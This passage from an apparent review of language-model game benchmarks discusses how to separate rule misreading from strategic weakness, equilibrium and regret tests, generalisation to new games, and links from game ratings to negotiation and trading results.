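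In most cases, it is harder to tell whether a model misread the rules or played badly. For the three weakest models, 56% of the deficit against the top six came from deals where they held weak hands, and the error that lost them the most was calling a bet with one. Shadarevian and colleagues describe this as a failure of basic hand strength. But in a game with unusual scoring, a model may call because it doesn't realise its hand is weak. Asking it which of two hands would win could separate the two explanations.

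### Changing the text and keeping the game

An experiment on rulebook length would compare a long and a short version of the rulebook, using the same engine, deals and opponents. If Llama gained 0.5 chips per game from the short version and the other models gained an average of 0.1, the extra 0.4 chips would be good evidence that Llama has more trouble than the others with the long version.

An editor who shortens a rulebook might leave out a rule that matters or make a good strategy more obvious. Researchers could also lengthen the rulebook of a small game by repeating true statements. If Llama then played that game worse, a larger state space couldn't be the reason. Using both methods would give small games with long rulebooks and large games with short ones, which the generator almost never produces by itself.

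The GENSTRAT tournament did not include shortened rulebooks. The closest test, described earlier, clarified one sentence at a time and changed decisions in only one of 12 games. This suggests that individual sentences rarely matter much, but it doesn't show whether the total amount of text does.

This comparison could require too many matches. In GENSTRAT's experiment with thinking budgets, 104 pairs of results gave an interval about 1.5 chips wide for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Narrowing it to 0.3 chips would take around 25 times as many pairs, or about 2,600, spread over enough games. Replaying only single decisions under both versions of the text would take less computation, as long as the researchers repeat each decision several times to allow for random variation.

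Changing the names in a familiar game tests something slightly different, namely whether a model is reading at all. Kuhn poker is a good candidate because its solution is known:

| Version of the prompt | What the model can rely on |
|---|---|
| The name "Kuhn poker" and no rules | Only recall |
| The name and the full rules | Recall or reading |
| New names for the game, cards and actions, with the full rules | Mostly reading and reasoning |
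| New names, and the lowest card now wins | Reading and reasoning, while recall is misleading |

The Game Reasoning Arena prompt, which names the game without explaining it, is an example of the first version. A model that plays well in the second version but badly in the third was probably relying on recall. One that plays well in the third but badly in the fourth may have recognised the game despite its new names and ignored the rest of the text. This comparison would complement GENSTRAT, which did not rename any known games. It could also show whether weak models misread even a one-page rulebook.

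LudoBench included a simple version of the first comparison. Its no-rulebook condition shows what models already know about published games. Adding the text of the rules improved every model's accuracy, but by no more than about seven percentage points overall. Some questions could be answered from the picture alone, so this figure understates how much the rules help on questions that depend on them.

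### Translating the rules into code

Another approach is to have the model write the rules as a program and let a search algorithm choose the moves. If the program is correct, the model must have worked out the rules, so any weakness in its own play would have to come from something else.

Lehrach and colleagues do this in several steps:

1. The agent plays a few games at random and keeps a record of them.
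2. A language model reads the rules and these records, then writes functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player can see, and the payoffs.
3. Every recorded move becomes a test of whether the program predicts what actually happened. The share of tests it passes is called its transition accuracy.
4. If a test fails, the model receives the error and revises the program, until it passes everything or runs out of attempts.
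5. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on promising ones, uses the program to choose moves.

In games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that fills in the unseen cards to fit what the player has observed. The researchers tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented. In nine of them, it matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

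*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) pits a language model against a search algorithm that uses a Connect Four program written by the same model. The search algorithm won 29–1. The model could write a correct program for the game but couldn't play it well, so its weakness was probably in looking ahead. However, Connect Four is so well known that the model may have remembered how to program it. Repeating the experiment with a newly generated game would give better evidence that the model can read rules.

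Perfect transition accuracy also doesn't guarantee a correct program, because the tests cover only situations that came up in the recorded games. If a phase occurs in 5% of random deals, there is a 60% chance that ten recorded deals won't include it. The program could get this phase completely wrong and still pass every test. A search algorithm might even steer towards the phase for a payoff that doesn't exist in the real game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a program that runs and one that has the rules right. Search can start as soon as the program runs, but it needs correct rules to play well.

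A test of how well a model reads rules would have to leave out the records of play, since the model could use them to correct a misread rule. The test could score the first version of the program, written from the rulebook alone, against the real engine.

GENSTRAT already has most of what is needed to measure rule-reading separately from strategic skill. It had a second model rebuild each game from the rulebook to find errors in the text. Most of the 82 differences between the rebuilt games and the originals were mistakes in the rebuilt games. GENSTRAT treated these mistakes as false alarms, but they could also measure how well the second model read the rules. If every competing model rebuilt every game, the organisers could compare the models' errors. Some errors would be programming mistakes rather than misreadings, so poor results would still need checking by hand.

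The programs could also help estimate how much misreading costs. Suppose three players face the same opponents on the same deals:

| Player | Average result |
|---|---|
| Search using the real engine | +0.8 chips |
| Search using the model's program | +0.6 chips |
| The model choosing its own moves | −0.4 chips |

The model's errors in the program lower the search algorithm's result by 0.2 chips. The remaining gap of one chip comes from everything else, including losing track of the position and weaker planning. These figures are invented, and the split wouldn't be exact in practice. While playing, a model may overlook a rule that it noticed while programming, and search algorithms have weaknesses too, especially in games with hidden cards.

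### Combining the tests

Researchers have tried most of these methods, but with different models and games:

| Method | Where it has been run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules quiz | LudoBench | Models averaged 36% on rules questions, hobbyists 89% |
| Checked answers before each move | GAMEBoT | Scores predicted overall match results |
| Counting errors by each side | MindGames | Opponents' errors dominated the Mafia ranking |
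| Clearer sentences | GENSTRAT | Decisions changed in one of 12 games |
| Shorter rulebooks | Not in GENSTRAT | – |
| Renamed familiar games | Not in GENSTRAT | – |
| Translation into code | Lehrach and colleagues | Matched or beat direct play in nine of ten games |

A quiz is the natural place to start because it takes few resources and shows which games a model misunderstands, so the more demanding experiments can concentrate on those games. If Llama's trouble with large games comes from reading, its quiz scores should fall as rulebooks get longer, and shorter rulebooks should help it more than they help other models. Its first attempts at programming the games should also contain errors that match its bad moves, such as counting a King at full value. If it answers nearly every question correctly and plays no better with a shorter rulebook, the −0.51 slope probably reflects a strategic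 weakness.

Llama might also answer questions about every rule correctly but fail to apply some of them when several matter at once, as GPT-4o did with *Pax Renaissance*. A shorter rulebook wouldn't necessarily help, because the model already understands the text. Combining many rules correctly while choosing a move is also a large part of playing a complicated game well, so there may be no clear line here between misreading and poor strategy.

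## Testing the ratings against perfect play, known opponents and new games

Tournament ratings are relative, so they can't be used to detect a mistake that all the models share, such as calling too many bets. A model may also earn a high rating through habits that happen to work against these opponents or in these 50 games. To check for these problems, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the models with perfect play, had them play fixed programs, and tested them on games outside the benchmark.

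### Playing against the equilibrium

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten models then played against an equilibrium policy in each of these games, playing every deal from both seats. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium policy on average when the players swap seats, so breaking even is the best possible result. The five frontier models about broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal (0.46 to 1.32).

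The intervals are so wide because the test has only four matches per model in each game, 1,080 in total. If the frontier models really lose a fifth of a chip per deal, this test could easily have missed it.

Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent also doesn't prove that a model plays the equilibrium itself. The timid Bob in Kuhn poker loses nothing by never bluffing against such an opponent, but an Alice who knows his habit can profit from it. Breaking even shows only that a model's moves are best responses to the equilibrium, and an opponent who plays differently might still be able to exploit them.

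### Regret, decision by decision

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. Regret is how much worse the chosen action was than the best one, assuming the rest of the deal followed the equilibrium. In the easiest third of the games, 98% of the frontier models' decisions had no regret, compared with 89% for the weakest models. In the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. A player makes about 2.4 moves in a match, so if mistakes were independent, a frontier model would play a match in one of the hardest games without a mistake about 84% of the time, and one of the weakest models about 41% of the time.

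GPT-6 Astra did best, with no regret in 99.1% of its decisions overall and at least 98.6% at every level of difficulty. Most of the other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest of the scored games. When two strong models choose different actions, often neither is wrong. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83% of the time.

These percentages measure how often a model makes a mistake, not how much it loses. They also include many easy decisions, such as folding the worst card to a bet, and any choice between equally good actions counts as correct.

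To solve a game, a program has to work out a policy for every information state, and most of the other 23 games have too many states for one machine. The researchers could score decisions this way in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third of the benchmark. Those two are presumably among the smaller ones, so 93% may overstate how well frontier models play hard games in general. The models differ most in the hard games, and for most of those games the only evidence of their strength is how they do against other players.

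Game Arena could run a similar check on some of its games. Plomecka and colleagues note that checkers and Four in a Row are weakly solved, which means someone has found a perfect strategy from the starting position. That strategy may not cover every position that two imperfect players could reach, so scoring every move would take more calculation.

### The same answer every time

In some situations, the equilibrium requires a player to choose at random, as Bob does when he bluffs with the Jack one time in three. Shadarevian and colleagues gave the models the same prompt ten times in situations like this and used total variation distance to measure how far their answers were from the equilibrium probabilities. When there are two actions, this is the difference between the model's probability of choosing one of them and the equilibrium probability of that action. If Bob never bluffed with the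 Jack, his distance would be 1/3.

The researchers conclude that no model randomises as the equilibrium does. After they subtracted the distance that chance alone would produce, GPT-5.4 was closest to the equilibrium, at a distance of 0.07 with an interval that reaches zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.19 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was furthest, at 0.43, but its requests used a fixed random seed, which made its ten answers repeat. The strongest models nearly always gave the more common action, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations.

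This predictability gives opponents little advantage in the games that could be solved. If a model played perfectly everywhere else and its opponent knew exactly how it behaved in these situations, the opponent would gain an average of 0.13 chips per deal against the weakest models and 0.06 against the strongest, and only 0.02 against GPT-6 Astra. The weaker models lose more partly because they more often settle on the rarer action.

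### Opponents with a known strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues tested how well models exploit an opponent whose strategy they know. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B write complete strategies, as programs, for both seats of 20 games. The programs could use randomness but saw only what a player in that seat would see. The system also turned each program into a written description. Independent readers given the descriptions of Claude's programs correctly predicted the programs' moves in all 755 sampled situations.

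Five models played against these programs with the opponent's strategy added to their rulebook, and three of them also played without it. On the same deals, those three scored an average of 0.72 more chips per game with the strategy than without it (0.19 to 1.30). The gain was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama, but only GPT-5.4's gain is statistically significant on its own.

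The tournament ratings also predicted results in these matches. A one-chip difference in rating corresponded to a difference in results of 1.10 chips when the models knew the strategy (0.76 to 1.41) and 0.92 when they didn't (0.24 to 1.58). This is some evidence that the ratings don't depend on the particular opponents in the tournament. The evidence would be stronger if people or search algorithms had written the programs, because programs written by language models may share those models' weaknesses.

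In five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models by efficiency:

efficiency = (result − worst response) / (best response − worst response)

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

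Scores slightly above 1 come from luck in the deals. Four of the five models exploited a disclosed strategy almost perfectly, including Gemma 4 31B, which ranks only in the middle of the leaderboard. These five small games therefore can't distinguish the better models.

The lower scores for hidden strategies don't necessarily indicate poor play. Against the Bob who never bluffs but otherwise plays the Kuhn equilibrium, Alice's best response wins 1/18 of a chip per deal, and her worst response loses 1/3. If she plays the equilibrium, she loses 1/18, so her efficiency is (−1/18 + 1/3) / (1/18 + 1/3), or 0.71. A sensible player who knows nothing about Bob would thus score about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flipping a coin for every decision would score 0.50 in this game, but random play could score higher or lower in other games, so Llama's 0.53 doesn't mean it was playing randomly.

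### When the best play depends on the field

In seed 4968, the three-card game in which GPT-6 Astra kept bluffing, a good move against one opponent is a bad move against another. In equilibrium, the player facing the Queen always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack 9 times in 13. A bet then comes from the Jack 9 times in 22, or 41% of the time, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the Queen. Any other rate of bluffing breaks the tie:

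| The other player's habit | Share of bets that are bluffs | Best reply with the Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0% | Fold |
| Bluffs with probability 9/13 | 41% | Either |
| Always bluffs | 50% | Call |

GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium as GPT-6 Astra but folded the Queen, which was right in this tournament because players who bet nearly always held the King. Its strength in the game is about +0.45. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against a Llama that always called, and its strength is −0.95. Yet folding the Queen and bluffing with the Jack both have zero regret against the equilibrium.

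A player who bluffed exactly 9 times in 13 would win these chips back in the long run, because Llama would also call when the other player had the King. But GPT-6 Astra tends to repeat the more common action. If it bluffed every time, half of its bets would be bluffs, and always calling would be the best reply. A player should never bluff against Llama but should always bluff against GPT-5.4, which folds the Queen. The game therefore rewards guessing correctly about the opponent, and a model's result depends as much on the other players as on the model.

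With so few matches, GPT-6 Astra's poor result in this game could still be bad luck. The ranking differs from the leaderboard by more than noise would explain in only five of the 50 games, and in those games the models are mostly close in strength. In seed 11520, for example, eleven of the twelve strengths lie between +0.03 and +0.12.

### Moving to new games

To test whether the ranking holds beyond the 50 games used to produce it, Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the generator. They predicted each model's strength in the new games from its earlier results, and fixed the predictions before any match was played. After 440 matches, the predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96 (0.84 to 0.99). The actual differences in strength were smaller than predicted, at about 0.81 chips for every chip predicted, although the interval for this figure includes 1.

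The next two sets of games were less similar to the benchmark. The first set had ten games, which came from a more general card-game generator and had no betting. The researchers built the six games in the second set with the same engine but without the betting-game generator, and chose their method of analysis before play began.

| Game or set | What players do | Rank correlation with the leaderboard |
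|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh games | Bet on hidden cards, as in the benchmark | 0.96 |
| Ten games without betting | Draft cards, use their effects, choose moves in secret | 0.83 |
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret goals, steal and guard cards, make accusations | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards from a shared market while avoiding a poisonous rank | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Decide when to end the game with a claim the opponent can challenge | 0.84 |
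| Board game | Move pieces on a partly hidden board with secret goals | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete with a rival product over several rounds | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract with four issues and private values | 0.82 |
| The last six games combined | | 0.95 |

Shadarevian and colleagues argue that the rise in correlation from 0.66–0.88 for single games to 0.95 for all six supports testing models on many games. Averaging alone would produce a rise of this size. If each game showed the same underlying ranking plus independent noise, and single games had a correlation of 0.80 with that ranking, the average of six would reach about 0.96. The noise includes luck as well as skills that matter in only one game. Each model played only about seven seat-swapped pairs of matches per game, so more matches in a single game would also have raised the correlation.

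Individual models were still stronger in some games than in others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but ranked between sixth and eighth of ten in the three card games.

All these games also share an engine, and their rulebooks come from the same kind of assembled text, so a model that is good at reading such rulebooks would do well in every set. Game Arena offers a more independent comparison because its games, prompts and software are different, but only six of its models appear in GENSTRAT. Their rank correlation across the two leaderboards is about 0.5, which is weak evidence because these are GENSTRAT's top six models and are only 0.27 chips apart.

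### What ten models can establish

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. All the correlations in the table do. But if the five frontier models always finished above the other five, and the order within each half were random, two such rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.76. Most of the single-game results are not far above that, so they mainly confirm that the frontier models are better than the rest.

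The combined result of 0.95 is stronger evidence, because agreement this close would occur only about once in a hundred times if the order within each half were random. But the test provides little evidence about the order of models that are almost tied on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 0.01 chips of each other in the benchmark and nearly tied in the new games too.

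### Is it just general ability?

A model that is better at everything would do well in both the old and the new games, even if neither measured strategic skill specifically. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this explanation with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used the text leaderboard from November 11, 2026, which adjusts for differences in style.

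For the ten models in the new games, LMArena has a rank correlation of 0.72 with GENSTRAT's leaderboard and also 0.72 with strength in the six new games. GENSTRAT's leaderboard has a correlation of 0.95 with the new games. A partial correlation estimates how much of this agreement remains after accounting for LMArena:

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.72²)] ≈ 0.90

If general ability, as measured by LMArena, explained all the agreement, the numerator would be zero. The researchers had planned a version of this test before looking up any LMArena scores. It used only the three games that were complete at the time, and gave 0.98 (0.76 to 1.00). They later added the result for all six games, which has a much wider interval, from 0.34 to 1.00.

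Much of the result depends on two models. GPT-6 Astra ranks first of the ten models in GENSTRAT and fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranks fifth in GENSTRAT and first on LMArena. Together they account for 32 of the 46 points of squared rank difference between the two leaderboards. Both do about as well in the new games as GENSTRAT predicts, which is why the partial correlation is so high. The test would be much more convincing with a few more models whose ranks differ this much between the leaderboards.

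LMArena is also a limited measure of general ability, because it reflects which chat responses people prefer. The models that win at cards may be better at long, careful calculation, which would also help them in mathematics and programming. Repeating the test with mathematics and programming scores would be a stricter check on whether the games measure something specific to strategy.

### Distance from known poker games

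Another possibility is that models win because they recognise a betting game as a variant of poker. If so, the leaderboard should predict results best in games that resemble Kuhn poker or Leduc poker, a slightly larger game that researchers often use. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how far each game is from these two, both in structure and in scores on the five axes.

When the researchers controlled for the five axes, a game's distance from Kuhn poker changed the frontier models' lead by no more than 0.1 chips in either direction. Without those controls, the lead grew by 0.26 to 0.35 chips for each standard deviation of distance. But games far from Kuhn poker tend to be more complex, and complex games separate the models more.

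The control leaves little to test when the distance is based on the axes, so the structural measure is more informative. The test also can't detect poker knowledge that helps equally in every betting game, such as how to compare the price of a call with the size of the pot. The ten games without betting are a better check for this. They produced a similar ranking, but with some changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from fifth place to seventh, behind two models with much lower ratings.

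### From games to negotiations and markets

Results from GENSTRAT's bargaining game suggest that a higher-rated model will get better deals when it negotiates on a company's behalf. The models' own earnings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the leaderboard, and with one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away. But the total value the two sides created had a correlation of only 0.54, which is not statistically significant with ten models. The ratings are therefore better evidence that a model will claim a large share than that it will find an agreement good for both sides.

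Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models in a market with real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. On average, they sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

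The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. A company might therefore not be able to tell from user satisfaction that its agent negotiates badly, which makes separate tests more valuable. But the experiment doesn't show that game ratings predict the outcome, because almost any benchmark would have ranked Opus above Haiku and neither model took part in GENSTRAT.

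General ability may also explain most of the differences in how well models negotiate. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and found a correlation of 0.93 between their negotiating scores and their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found a weaker link between scores on general benchmarks and results in a buying and selling game. A game rating is useful here only if it predicts negotiating results better than an ordinary exam does.

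Results also depend on the choice of negotiation. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Mistral-Small found one scenario the hardest, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B struggled most with another. A company that tests models on a single negotiation could easily pick the wrong one for its other negotiations. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had both models and trained students play scenarios from business-school courses. A representative frontier model matched or outperformed the students. Human results like these provide a reference point that a tournament among models lacks, and they can be collected even for games too complicated to solve.

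Financial markets are a less useful test because luck has a large effect on returns. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models on historical US stock data. Returns from two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. If returns are roughly normally distributed, measuring the difference between two models' average returns with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 170 runs per model. In 91 runs, no model earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain.

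With this much noise, a weak correlation is hard to interpret. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.054) between LMArena scores and stock returns, and good results in one market didn't carry over to another. In Qian, Jiang and colleagues' *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models designed trading strategies for Chinese shares. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, as it does in GENSTRAT, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts. A trader also competes with thousands of others whose knowledge is already reflected in prices, so skill at a two-player card game may help little.

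These studies compare realistic tasks with chat ratings or exams, not with ratings from game tournaments. A more direct test would be to repeat *Project Deal* with the models from a tournament, after recording predictions of the prices they would negotiate. Shadarevian and colleagues also fixed their predictions in advance for their ten new games.

### Repeated play, larger groups and tools

Many real negotiations differ from these games in ways that could change the ranking. A company may deal with the same supplier for years, and both sides learn each other's habits. GENSTRAT's market game lasts several rounds, but models carry no memory from one match to the next. Predictability would be a greater disadvantage in a long relationship. An opponent who knew how a typical top model chooses when it should randomise could gain about 6 chips over a hundred deals. Researchers could test learning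 by having models play the same hidden program a hundred times and checking whether their efficiency rises from around 0.8 towards 1.

With three or more players, perfect play is also a less useful standard. An equilibrium policy guarantees a player's average result in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a three-player game, where two players can cooperate against the third. None of GENSTRAT's games has more than two players. Game Arena includes team games, but a model's partner is always another copy of itself, so a high rating doesn't show that the model can work with people or with other companies' models. Plomecka and colleagues list games with several parties and partly shared interests among the areas they want to cover better.

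A deployed agent may also have tools and a carefully written prompt. Tools could narrow the gap between models, since a program can solve a small betting game exactly, or widen it if only the strongest models can turn the rules into correct code. It is also unclear how much prompts matter. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found that results in video games could vary by more than a standard deviation even with well-crafted prompts. But in *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices.
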